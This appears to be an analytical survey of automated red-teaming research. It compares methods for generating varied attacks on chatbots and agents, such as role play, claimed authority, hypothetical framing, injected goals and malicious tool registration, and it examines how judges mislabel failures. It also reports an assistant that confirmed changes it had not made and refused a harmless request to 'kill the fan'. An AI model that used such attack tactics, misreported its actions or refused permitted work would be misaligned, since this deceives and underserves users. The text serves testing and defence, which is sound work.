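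Meta had tuned Llama 2 7B Chat heavily against toxic output, but the generator still found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier scored as toxic. The paper's main examples look a lot like false alarms. In one, the chatbot denies that college football is a real activity, and the classifier puts the probability of toxicity at 51%. In another, it replies that a child can't do anything for a parent, which scores 85%. These are bad answers, but few readers would call them toxic. The system prompt instructed the model to explain why whenever a question made no sense, which may be why it objected to sensible ones.

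Sixteen people, all members of the research team or their colleagues, also tried to elicit toxic responses from the model, but none of their 100 attempts scored above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that automated red-teaming is effective. It could also mean that the generator had learned to elicit whatever text the classifier scores as toxic, while the people were trying to elicit text that was actually toxic.

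Novelty rewards may also weaken over a long run. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on similarity in meaning to past prompts encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training continues. This may be because each new prompt is compared with a growing history. If 10,000 earlier prompts have an average similarity of 0.2 to a new one, the total is 2,000, and repeating the meaning of one of them exactly adds less than 1. A reward term for wording would detect a verbatim copy, but both the wording and meaning terms could miss a good paraphrase.

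### Archives with a place for each kind of failure

Another approach, quality-diversity search, keeps a grid of test cases and replaces a case only with a better one of the same kind. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this to attacks on language models. Its main grid, called an archive, crosses ten categories of risk with ten styles of attack, such as role play or a false claim of authority. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

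A small version for the bank might have nine cells. The figures are invented and represent a classifier's estimates of the probability that the reply to the stored prompt breaks the rule.

| Rule | Claimed authority | Role play | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unauthorised refunds | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| No tax advice | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| No customer's details to another | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

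In each round, the program picks a stored prompt at random, such as one that claims authority to get a refund. It then picks a destination cell, favouring those with low scores. In this example, the cell's risk is the exposure of customers' details and its style is role play. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, first to change the risk and then to change the style. If the result is too close in wording to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the assistant answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. The judge votes several times, seeing the two answers in both orders, and the program stores the prompt that drew the worse answer in the cell.

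The older algorithm behind this method, which *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out line by line, makes a random change first and then works out which cell the result belongs in. This method chooses the cell first, which avoids a classifier that could misfile prompts and directs the search to neglected areas. However, a prompt can still end up in the wrong cell. The judge looks only at the answers, so a role-play attack that has lost its role play could still win. For 95% of the prompts found against Llama 2 7B Chat, a separate classifier confirmed that the answers violated the assigned risk category, but it didn't check whether the prompts matched their assigned style.

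After 2,000 rounds against that model, about 92% of the stored prompts were successful according to GPT-4. That figure isn't comparable with the 42% from Perez and colleagues, because it covers only the prompts that remained in the archive, while theirs covers everything their generator wrote. Every cell in the bank's grid is full, but the success rate would be five out of nine if a score of 0.5 counts as a failure. In one of their experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues call the share of filled cells "coverage". Filling every cell is a much weaker result than finding a failure in each.

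A single trick can often work in many cells, so the archive can fill with near copies of it. The wording filter is meant to prevent this, and it discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the prompts are on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. For a tester who wants different failures, the added variety seems worth seven fewer successes in a hundred. But the filter compares a prompt only with its immediate parent, so two prompts with different parents can still end up alike.

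The grid also determines which differences between prompts count. In their cybersecurity experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues crossed ten types of attack with ten bands of prompt length. A full archive therefore has 100 prompts but only ten types of attack. An automatic judge scored every prompt as successful, while human experts judged 80% to 94% successful, depending on the target.

An archive can lose real findings too. If the bank's assistant wrongly refunds both overdraft fees and foreign-transaction fees, and both failures come from claimed authority, the archive keeps only one of them. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* similarly criticizes methods that start from broad categories of harm because they can omit rare cases. Smaller categories would help, but someone has to define them, and more of the cells may describe requests no customer would make.

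### A separate reward for each goal

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method developed at OpenAI that uses a language model to define the failures to look for. The method first collects a long list of goals and then trains a generator to achieve them. The goals are easy to vary because they don't have to work as attacks.

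Each goal comes with its own test of success. In one example, the goal is to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the test is whether the reply urges daily exercise. A language model can write hundreds of such pairs from a couple of examples, or extract them from an existing collection of attacks that people wrote. During training, the generator receives a goal and a simple attempt at it, and writes an attack. A judging model then answers yes or no to whether the target's reply passes the test, and its probability of "yes" becomes the reward.

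With a single reward for toxicity, the question about being invisible could be rewarded under every goal on the list. With a separate criterion for each goal, it gets no reward when the goal is daily exercise. The researchers ask for narrow criteria for the same reason. A reply that explains how to commit a different crime shouldn't count when the goal concerns embezzlement.

For unsafe content, the reward averages the goal's own score with a score from OpenAI's general moderation tool. A reply that is thoroughly unsafe but unrelated to the goal can therefore still receive half the full reward. A further reward for staying close to the simple attempt steers the generator back toward its goal.

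Varied goals did not guarantee varied attacks. Beutel and colleagues found that the generator often learned a few tactics and used them for every goal, even though it scored well on standard diversity measures. A tester would then see 200 different requests that all exploit the same weakness. To address this, they had the generator make several attempts in a row, with access to its earlier ones, and rewarded it more for a success that differed from them. Their measure of difference focuses on style and tactics, so changing only the subject counts for little. They report that the resulting attacks were highly effective and considerably more diverse than those from earlier general methods.

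The list of goals also contains irrelevant output. For prompt injection, the researchers asked for goals that were "fairly random and irrelevant", and one example was to tell the user they had won a car. Such goals make sense when any instruction hidden in a web page counts as an attack, because obeying even a silly one means the defence has failed. For the bank's five rules, most of those goals would be out of scope, and a generator that achieved all of them would still have tested little of what the bank cares about. Someone has to check the goals before training begins, although reading 200 short goals is much quicker than reading thousands of flagged results.

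### Choosing by variety and success together

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes a more recent method that searches for variety and for failures separately, then combines the two scores. It first trains a generator for novelty alone. A prompt's novelty is a weighted average of how much it differs in meaning and in wording from the other prompts in its batch, with a default weight of 0.6 on meaning. The score compares prompts only within a batch of eight, so it can't detect a theme that recurs in every batch. A second model then paraphrases the prompts, which is meant to keep the search from producing random or irrelevant text.

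The second stage trains the generator to provoke toxic replies. It sends each prompt to the target several times and uses the most toxic reply, and it keeps novelty as part of the reward. A KL penalty holds the generator close to the first stage's version at the beginning and then relaxes. To choose the final version, Lee and Lee use the harmonic mean of diversity *D* and toxicity *T*, both between 0 and 1:

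HM = 2*DT* / (*D* + *T*)

The harmonic mean of diversity and toxicity is low if either score is low. A generator with perfect diversity and a toxicity of 0.1 would have an ordinary average of 0.55 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, so a generator can't score well by producing varied but harmless requests.

In the main comparison, *D* is one minus Self-BLEU. ToxiPrompt scored 0.97 for diversity and 0.651 for toxicity, for a harmonic mean of 0.779. CALM, the best of four competitors, scored 0.768 and 0.610, for a harmonic mean of 0.680. Most of ToxiPrompt's lead comes from more varied wording, since its harmonic mean would still have been about 0.75 with CALM's toxicity score. Several of its five most toxic examples contain text in other languages, and mixing languages lowers the overlap between prompts whether or not it exposes a different weakness.

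Curiosity-driven red-teaming came last in this comparison on both diversity and toxicity. Lee and Lee ran it with a different model, so the result might reflect a real weakness or the sensitivity to weights that Hong and colleagues warned about.

Combining two averages can also hide how many different failures a generator found. Suppose one generator writes 50 varied but harmless prompts and 50 copies of a single prompt that works. Another writes 50 varied prompts that all work and 50 copies of a harmless one. Both have a diversity of about 0.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, so their harmonic means are both about 0.5, even though the first found one failure and the second found 50. Measuring diversity only among the successful prompts, as Hong and colleagues did, would distinguish them.

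Three people also rated how harmful the replies were, and gave ToxiPrompt an average of 0.85 and CALM 0.52. This makes it less likely that the toxicity classifier was simply wrong. But they rated 20 replies per method, drawn from that method's 30 most harmful, so the ratings don't apply to either method's ordinary output.

### Varying what an agent does

Wording matters less when the target is an agent, because two very different requests can lead it to do the same thing. Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *SIRAJ*, therefore try to vary the agent's trajectory, their term for the sequence of tools it uses. For example, an agent might leak a password by emailing it or by posting it on social media.

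Their generator reads the list of tools available to an agent and proposes six specific outcomes for a broad risk, such as leaking private information. It then writes five test cases for each outcome. Its input includes the earlier cases for that outcome and instructions to use a different trajectory or a different hostile element in the agent's environment, such as a malicious email.

The researchers tested this on 16 agents, with four risk categories per agent and 30 cases per category. When the generator wrote all 30 cases independently, they contained an average of 15.6 distinct trajectories. Listing the outcomes first raised this average to 18.3. Most of the improvement came from showing the generator its earlier cases, which raised the average to 28.4 out of a possible 30 and needed no extra training.

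Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed benchmark, averaged 5.8 distinct trajectories per combination, but it had far fewer test cases. When the researchers cut their generated set to the same size, its average fell to 6.6. The generated set is therefore only slightly more varied at equal size, and its main advantage is that it can grow without much repetition.

GPT-5 identifies these trajectories from the test case, which is supposed to produce them, but the agent may refuse or take another route. A generator can also make a trajectory look new by adding a pointless step, such as checking the calendar before sending the same email. Some cases may not describe failures. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to email the user's own social security number to a friend. The request is unwise, but it's debatable whether an agent should refuse it, and a bank that counted it as a leak might be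 measuring something it doesn't want to prevent.

In a second stage, another model rewrites each case to make it more persuasive, using the record of what the agent did last time. Changing what a case tests is often the easiest way to make it succeed, so the instructions require the model to preserve the original risk, outcome, intent and trajectory. When the researchers trained a small model to do the rewriting, they also rewarded faithfulness to the original case. A successful attack earns 1 point, keeping the risk category earns 0.1, keeping the trajectory earns 0.1, and keeping the outcome and harmful intent together earns 0.2.

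A rewrite that changes the test completely therefore loses 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points. A rewrite that abandons only the planned trajectory loses 0.1 points, so it is worthwhile if the gain exceeds ten percentage points. Such rewrites could remove some of the variety from the first stage, and a tester would need to count the trajectories in the successful attacks to find out.

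## Experiments on what variety costs in success and realism

A generator that must keep changing topics can't keep sending the request that works best, so variety should lower its success rate somewhat. Realistic wording should also lower it, because customers seldom phrase a question in the way most likely to make an assistant fail. Researchers measured both effects in 2026, and their figures vary widely between methods.

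### The cost of new topics and natural wording

Hu and colleagues, who developed Jailbreak-Zero at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, score each version of their generator on success, coverage, diversity and realism. The simplest version is a language model that reads a safety policy and writes thousands of prompts meant to make the target violate it. It gets no example attacks or list of tactics.

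For *P* policies and *L* languages, the measures are

coverage = (1/*PL*) Σ [*x* > *N*]

diversity = (1/*PL*) Σ *n*

fidelity = (1/*P*) Σ PPL(real) / PPL(generated)

For coverage and diversity, the sum runs over every combination of policy and language. In each combination, *x* is the number of unique successful prompts, and the bracket is 1 if *x* exceeds the threshold *N* and 0 otherwise. The variable *n* is the number of topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts. A program finds the topics by grouping prompts with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

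Fidelity measures realism. It covers only English prompts, and its sum is over the policies. PPL is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability a language model gives each successive word. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

In the experiments below, the generator wrote 20,000 English prompts for each of the 14 policies instead of the usual 10,000, and a policy still counted as covered when more than 10% of its prompts succeeded. The generator was Gemma 3 27B, the target was Llama 3.1 8B and the judge was Llama Guard 3, all open models. The target answered each prompt five times, and a prompt succeeded only if the judge marked all five replies as unsafe. A prompt that works nine times in ten would pass this test only 59% of the time. The rule removes prompts that succeed by chance, but it doesn't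 correct consistent errors by the judge, such as always misclassifying a certain kind of reply.

| Version of the untrained generator | Coverage | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Asked for new topics | 57.1% | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| Steered toward real prompts, weight 0.1 | 64.3% | 18.9% | 188.8 | 0.483 |
| Steered toward real prompts, weight 0.2 | 57.1% | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |
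| Asked for new topics and steered, weight 0.1 | 50.0% | 15.2% | 215.5 | 0.480 |

The team let the generator write half of its prompts as usual. To get new topics in the other half, they showed it a successful prompt each time and told it to choose a different topic. The number of topics rose by 15% and the success rate fell by 23%. If the ordinary half succeeded at the usual rate, the other half succeeded only 11% or 12% of the time, little more than half as often. Coverage also dropped, but only one policy out of 14 fell below the 10% threshold, so the drop is less serious than it looks.

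It isn't clear that asking the generator for new topics made it find more topics in total. The basic version had about 4,200 successes per policy and the version asked for new topics had about 3,300, but the diversity score uses at most 1,000 of them. The basic version could therefore cover fewer topics per thousand successes and still cover more topics over the whole run.

To make the generated prompts more realistic, Hu and colleagues mixed the generator's next-word probabilities with those of a second model, which they had tuned on real user prompts. Giving the second model a weight of 0.2 lowered the perplexity of the generated prompts from about 2.1 to about 2.0 times that of real prompts. This barely noticeable improvement came with a 40% drop in the generator's successes and a drop of a tenth in the number of topics it covered. Hu and colleagues describe the reductions in success and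 coverage as minor, which seems to understate them.

### Why training can improve every measure and leave a trade-off

The team then trained the generator with direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of texts and makes it more likely to write the preferred one in each pair. In most pairs, the preferred prompt had drawn five unsafe replies and the other at most three. To increase variety, they collected 5,000 successful prompts per policy and repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar until 2,000 remained. To increase realism, they added pairs in which both prompts worked but one read more like something a real user would write.

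| Training data for each policy | Coverage | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| 2,000 successes as found | 92.9% | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 varied successes | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| 2,000 successes as found, 1,000 realism pairs | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| 2,000 varied successes, 1,000 realism pairs | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

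The generator trained on both varied successes and realism pairs beats the untrained one on every measure. No trained generator beats another on every measure, and the trained generator with the highest success rate is less varied and less realistic than the untrained one.

These results are compatible because nearly 80% of the untrained generator's prompts failed. Training could replace those with successful prompts that covered more topics and used more natural language, so success, variety and realism could all improve together. A trained generator has fewer failures to replace. If most of its prompts already work, extra variety or realism has to displace some of them.

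One generator Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The generators that no other generator dominates form the Pareto frontier, where improving on one measure means doing worse on another. Training moved the frontier outward, but choosing among generators on the new frontier still involves trade-offs. Hu and colleagues call their trained generator Pareto-optimal, but their comparison can show only that none of the other versions they tried dominates it.

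The tradeoff between variety and success also depends on how the generator is made to vary its prompts. Training it on a varied set of successful prompts, instead of the successful prompts as found, raised the number of topics by 90% and lowered the success rate by only 7%. This was a much better tradeoff than asking the untrained generator for new topics. A likely reason is that the trained generator learned to prefer varied prompts that had already worked, whereas the untrained generator, when told to change topic, moved to subjects where it had no evidence of a weakness.

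Scoring 20,000 prompts five times each requires 100,000 replies from the target for every policy, and the training data came from prompts scored this way. Because of this preparation, the trained and untrained generators had unequal total budgets even though they got equal numbers of attempts. *Fair ASR* (2026) shows how much the choice of budget can matter when comparing attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. An attack called ReNeLLM generally needed fewer calls to the target than its competitors but more calls to the generator. Rainbow Teaming, which fills a grid with attacks of different kinds, needed more calls to the target and far fewer to the generator. No attack needed the fewest calls to both the target and the generator at every level of success.

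Training for variety can also fail. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) penalized similar attacks while training a small attack generator, Qwen3-8B. When another copy of Qwen3-8B was the target and judge, the penalty slightly reduced success on the kinds of goals used in training but raised both diversity and success on other goals. When Gemma 3 12B was the target and judge, adding the penalty to the settings that had worked best without it caused training to collapse, and the generator succeeded very rarely even on the kinds of goals used in training.

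Getting variety may mean giving up more success and realism when the target is safer, because fewer prompts work. Hu and colleagues twice trained a target to refuse the attacks they had found. The untrained generator's success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%, and its topics fell from 196 to 165. For a generator that they retrained each time the target changed, the success rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and topics fell from 321 to 306. They tested newer models only on a fixed list of harmful requests. Against GPT-5, their method succeeded on 23% of these at low reasoning effort and on none at medium effort, because OpenAI's service rejected most of the prompts outright. The measured trade-offs between success, variety and realism therefore come from small Llama models, and they could be quite different for a current product.

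### More failures or more kinds of failure

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) studies two navigation assistants, two assistants that control a car's lights, windows and heating, and chatbots answering unsafe questions. BMW supplied one of the navigation assistants and one of the car-control assistants.

Their earlier tool, STELLAR, describes each test as a list of features, such as a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4 and a polite tone. A language model turns the list into a request. STELLAR keeps the lists that drew the worst replies, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and tries again. This finds many failures, but they tend to be similar to the first ones found.

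The researchers built two variants that also reward a test for being far from the failures in an archive. Both regularly discard the weakest tests. STELLAR-D replaces them with random ones, while STELLAR-DS draws a batch of random candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive. The researchers tried every method on 18 combinations of system and language model, with six runs of two hours each.

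To measure variety, they pooled the failures from all methods and clustered them by the embeddings of the request and reply. Coverage here is the share of clusters in which a method has at least one failure. The table averages the results over the language models for four of the five systems.

| System | Failures: STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random | Coverage: STELLAR | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
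| Unsafe questions | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open version | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open version | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

STELLAR-DS found 25% to 44% fewer failures than STELLAR on these systems, but its failures fell into more clusters. These counts are hard to reconcile with Sorokin and colleagues' conclusion that STELLAR-DS detects failures at a comparable rate. On BMW's car-control prototype, random testing found nearly as many failures as STELLAR-DS (144 against 147) and had the same coverage, 96%.

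Random testing and STELLAR-DS also had the same average coverage over all five systems, 78%. The archive and the replacement of weak tests therefore seem to restore variety that the guided search had lost. The main gain over random testing is more failures, with about the same spread.

For each comparison, the researchers calculated coverage on equal samples, drawing from each method as many failures as the least productive method had found. Suppose STELLAR finds 200 failures of 15 kinds and random testing finds 70 failures of 13 kinds. A sample of 70 from STELLAR's failures might contain only 11 kinds, so STELLAR would look less varied even though it had found more kinds overall. Equal samples are the right comparison for a team that can read only 70 failures, but a team that can group all the failures automatically and read one from each group would want to know the total number of kinds.

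The reported failures were flagged automatically. GPT-4o mini judged the replies, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.79 for unsafe questions and 0.71 for navigation. The navigation score is based on only 30 replies, which ten people at BMW rated. For car control, the judge scored 0.96, and a program also compared the car's final state with what the user had asked for. Because STELLAR searches for replies with bad scores, it may find more of the replies that the judge gets wrong, so some of its lead could be false alarms.

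A BMW specialist examined failures from one set of car-control runs, reading 20 tests from each cluster, and considered all the types of failure realistic. The assistant sometimes ignored part of a multi-part request, switched off headlights that nobody had mentioned, or confirmed changes it hadn't made. It also refused a request to "kill the fan", probably because "kill" looked dangerous. The specialist advised merging related clusters, which left six types of failure. Reaching more clusters therefore doesn't always mean finding more kinds of failure, especially when differences are small.

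### How attacks narrow when only success counts

STELLAR's tests clustered because it selected and recombined them. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied a similar effect in a generator trained with reinforcement learning while its target was also trained to resist. The generator was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model.

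For each harmful request in the training set, the generator wrote 16 attacks. An attack earned 1 if a classifier judged it successful and 0 otherwise. Training then compared each result with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the four successful attacks more likely and the other 12 less likely. A successful copy of an old attack gets the same advantage as a successful new one. After every two generator updates, the target trained on successful attacks paired with refusals. Each of three runs had 24 generator updates and 12 target updates.

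Tava measured variety on 26 other harmful requests, with eight attacks on each. Attack diversity retention is the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request, summed over all requests and divided by the same sum for the untrained generator. A value of 0.63 means the attacks lost 37% of their original spread. Success is the share of requests on which the generator's first attack worked against the original target, before any of the target's own training.

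| Run | Spread retained (95% interval) | Spread retained, similar lengths only | First-attack success | Successes using a hypothetical framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 4% to 85% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 (0.54–0.75) | 0% to 58% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 0% to 77% | 32% |

The attacks grew longer during training, and even before training, longer attacks tended to have embeddings that were closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss of spread shrank to about 30%. The intervals were wider but all below 1, so length doesn't seem to explain the whole decline.

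The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because they reflect the choice of requests but not how results would vary with other training runs or another sample of attacks from the same generator. Tava had planned to count diversity as reduced when the whole interval lay below 0.75 and the attacks still worked. None of the runs met this standard at the checks after rounds 4 and 8. Tava decided to stop at round 12 partly because of the budget, after seeing that all three intervals had recently fallen below 0.75. Stopping at such a moment can exaggerate an effect, so Tava treats the intervals as nominal. The three runs provide good evidence that some narrowing occurred, but do not establish its exact size.

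A shorter experiment could have led to the opposite conclusion. In run 2, the spread rose to 1.66 times its original value after two updates, and in run 1 it stayed above its original value for eight updates.

Runs 1 and 3 ended with the same spread but different tactics. In run 1, 79% of the successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In run 3, only 32% did, and three other tactics each accounted for at least 17%. A tester who saw only the embedding distances would think the two generators were equally varied. The tactic labels are also uncertain, since they came from the same embedding model and no person checked them.

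Tava had no comparison group and so couldn't show whether training the target contributed to the narrowing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updates to the target delayed the narrowing, but the conditions converged by iteration 24. Continuing to train the target may force the generator to look for new attacks for a while, but it doesn't seem to replace a reward for variety.

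### Adaptive search against stored prompts

Stored prompts keep their original variety, but they can't follow up a weakness. Zhang and colleagues compared their adaptive framework, CART, with a baseline that sent stored seed prompts to the target unchanged. The targets were seven large models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B or Phi-4-mini. Claude wrote CART's tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the replies in both conditions.

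The seeds came in three collections: 76 cases based largely on security frameworks, 760 from benchmarks of harmful requests, and 3,254 for agents that use tools. CART ran for 1,000 rounds on each of the first two collections and 3,200 on the agent cases. For every target with a baseline, it found a higher failure rate and average risk than the stored seeds did. On the harmful requests, the failure rate for GLM-5.2 was 15 percentage points higher. On the agent cases, the stored seeds exposed almost no failures, while CART found many in every target.

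CART often uses Thompson sampling to decide what to test next. For each risk category, it draws a random number from Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1), where *f* is the number of failures in *n* tests, and tests the category with the highest draw. A category with eight failures in ten tests gives draws that average 0.75. An untested category gives draws anywhere between 0 and 1, so it can still be chosen. In the agent tests, CART tested malicious tool registration most, where an attacker offers the agent a harmful tool, and most of the failures occurred there.

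This is why Zhang and colleagues warn that CART's failure rates don't estimate how often a model fails in deployment. Suppose the bank's assistant mishandles 40% of difficult refund requests and 5% of everything else. If 90% of the tests in a search are difficult refund requests, the measured failure rate will be 36.5%. If only 2% of customers' messages are difficult refund requests, the assistant will fail 5.7% of the time in deployment. The true figure would probably be lower still, because the generator also makes each test harder than an ordinary question.

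CART instructs its generator to vary the persona, language, format and other features of each test, and to record what it changed. But the comparison with stored seeds reports failure rates and risk scores, not the number of distinct failures, so it doesn't show whether CART found more kinds of failure. A search could raise both the failure rate and the average risk by finding the same serious weakness many times.

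On some abilities, CART found less risk than the stored prompts did. In the tests of how Kimi K2.6 follows instructions, the average risk on a five-point scale was 0.17 with CART and 0.52 with the stored harmful requests. The two sets of tests weren't matched, so the gap may reflect a difference in difficulty, but it is still a reason to keep running the stored prompts alongside an adaptive search.

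Zhang and colleagues also tested Kimi with every combination of the seven models as test generator and judge. Kimi's measured failure rate ranged from 8% to 77%. With stored prompts, it never exceeded 5.5%, or about four failures. The choice of generator accounted for 74% of the variation between combinations, and the choice of judge for 6%. Tests generated by GPT-5.5 had by far the highest average failure rate, at 58%, compared with 13% for Gemini's.

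The choice of judge had a small effect on average but a large one in some cases. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, Kimi failed 28% of them with Claude as judge and 77% with Gemini as judge. Some of that gap may be due to different tests, because each judge's verdicts also guided the search. To examine the verdicts alone, the team had six other models review 282 results from a run in which Kimi was generator, target and judge. They agreed with nearly all of Kimi's pass-or-fail verdicts but less consistently with its reasons and risk scores. This agreement makes careless mistakes by one judge less likely, but all seven models could still be wrong in the same way about what counts as a failure.

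## What people find when they check flagged failures

The share of flagged results that reviewers uphold varies widely. In two studies from 2026, reviewers upheld 188 of 196 flagged results in one and 19 of 312 in the other. Both studies tested recent commercial models and used language models as judges. Differences in how rare real failures were and in what each judge had to decide explain much of the gap.

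### From 312 flags to 19 failures

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two models behave as their developers say they do. The team, at Oregon State University, used the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which are long documents about each model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They found 56 claims about self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and fairness. A tester can check only 29 of these by sending prompts, because most of the others concern internal workings or tests that outsiders can't repeat. For 11 of the 29, the right test is whether the model refuses.

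LEST starts from 97 seeds from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. Claude refused 94 of the seeds and GPT-5.5 refused 93. A program then altered the seeds. It could swap words for near-synonyms, add or delete an adjective or adverb, switch between first and third person, paraphrase the whole request, or replace one social group with another, and it could combine several of these changes in sequence. The program didn't receive the targets' replies, so it couldn't learn to exploit the judges as an adaptive generator might.

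The team sent 1,836 altered prompts to both models. Three classifiers labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and the team used the majority label. They flagged a reply if the model had refused the seed but seemed to comply with the altered version. This produced 126 flags for Claude and 186 for GPT-5.5. Three researchers then judged whether each altered prompt still had the seed's harmful intent. Unless the prompt had clearly lost that intent, they also judged whether the reply really complied.

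| What the reviewers decided | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt had lost its harmful intent | 159 | 51% |
| The prompt had kept its intent, or might have, but the reply did not comply | 94 | 30% |
| The reviewers could not settle whether it was a real failure | 40 | 13% |
| The prompt had kept its intent and the reply complied | 19 | 6% |

The generator therefore caused about half of the flags. The judges may have labelled many of those replies correctly, since a model that answers a harmless question has complied with it. The reviewers didn't check this, so some of the 159 could also involve judging errors. Even if all 40 unsettled flags were real failures, precision would be only 19%.

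The three judges, voting together, also did badly on the remaining prompts, where the intent had survived or might have. The reviewers reached a firm view on 113 replies to these prompts and found that only 19 complied. This may be because a classifier with two labels has no suitable label for a reply that neither refuses nor helps, such as one that answers a question about self-harm with sympathy and a helpline number.

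Moshood and colleagues sent every flagged prompt four more times, and the judges labelled about 80% of the new replies as compliance. Repeating the tests would not have exposed invalid prompts, which can get a helpful answer every time, or errors that a judge makes consistently.

Precision also varied widely by subject. Of the 43 flags about violent or otherwise harmful content, 13 (30%) were real failures, compared with five of the 209 about fairness and one of the 60 about self-harm.

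Fairness prompts may lose their intent more easily than others. Deleting one adjective can remove the social group from a request, so "explain why foreign workers are lazy" (an invented example) becomes a request about workers in general. When the last change to a prompt was a deletion, the judges flagged 31 of 108 attempts on fairness and 2 of 118 on the other subjects. Fairness prompts also went through fewer filters. The team didn't check swaps of social groups for similarity in meaning, and it didn't run its harmfulness filter on fairness prompts because the filter had misclassified some harmful ones as harmless.

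### Why the flagged prompts were worse than the rest

Moshood and colleagues also checked a general sample of 150 altered prompts and found that 89.3% had kept their harmful intent, compared with only 28.2% of the flagged prompts. Most flagged prompts were therefore invalid even though most of the test set was valid, as the selection-effect formula predicts when judges flag invalid cases far more often than valid ones.

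The study's counts allow a rough estimate of those two rates. The models refused the original seed in 3,417 of the attempts with altered prompts. If 10.7% of those attempts used an invalid prompt, as in the general sample, there were about 365 invalid attempts and 3,050 valid ones. The judges flagged 159 of the invalid attempts, or 44%, and 88 of the valid ones, or 2.9%. Excluding the 65 flagged attempts where reviewers couldn't settle the prompt's intent, invalid prompts account for 64% of the flags. These rates are close to the 40% and 3% in the bank's invented example. The 44% is uncertain, though, because the general sample contained only 16 prompts that had not clearly kept their intent.

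Even the general sample was less good than 89.3% suggests, since only 66% of it met the team's standard for being understandable.

One of the filters may have made matters worse. To avoid near copies, the program kept a prompt only if its wording differed enough from the seed and from the other versions already kept. It measured this by Jaccard distance, the share of the distinct words in two prompts that appear in only one of them. Two prompts that share six of ten distinct words are 0.4 apart. The team tried several minimum distances:

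| Minimum distance | Prompts kept | Seeds covered | Prompts per covered seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 11,081 | 97 | 114 |
| 0.40 | 1,849 | 87 | 21 |
| 0.60 | 205 | 48 | 4 |

The team chose 0.40, and the harmfulness filter then removed 13 more prompts. Compared with 0.20, this setting removed 83% of the prompts and lost only ten seeds, which seems worthwhile when every prompt goes to two commercial models. A setting of 0.60 would have lost another 39 seeds.

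However, the rule favours prompts that have moved away from their seeds, and the program also started with the most heavily altered versions. Both choices should make prompts more likely to have lost their original intent, so a filter meant to remove repetition could have raised the share of invalid prompts. The study doesn't show whether this happened, because the team tested the models only with the middle set. For the same reason, the sweep shows how many seeds each setting kept but not how many real failures each would have found.

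### What the 19 failures amounted to

The broader search found problems that the stored prompts had missed. Both models refused more than 95% of the seeds, but the 19 real failures contradicted six of the nine documented claims that the seeds could test by refusal. Two more claims could be tested by refusal but had no suitable seed. Moshood and colleagues list these two as not covered, which is better than implying that they were tested and held up.

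The six contradictions rest on few replies, though. Four of the contradicted claims are about how Claude handles self-harm, where the study's breakdown lists only one confirmed failure by Claude, so a single reply counts against all four. Claude's six confirmed failures on violent or otherwise harmful content contradicted neither of the two claims tested there. The number of contradicted claims depends as much on how the researchers matched seeds to claims as on how often the model failed.

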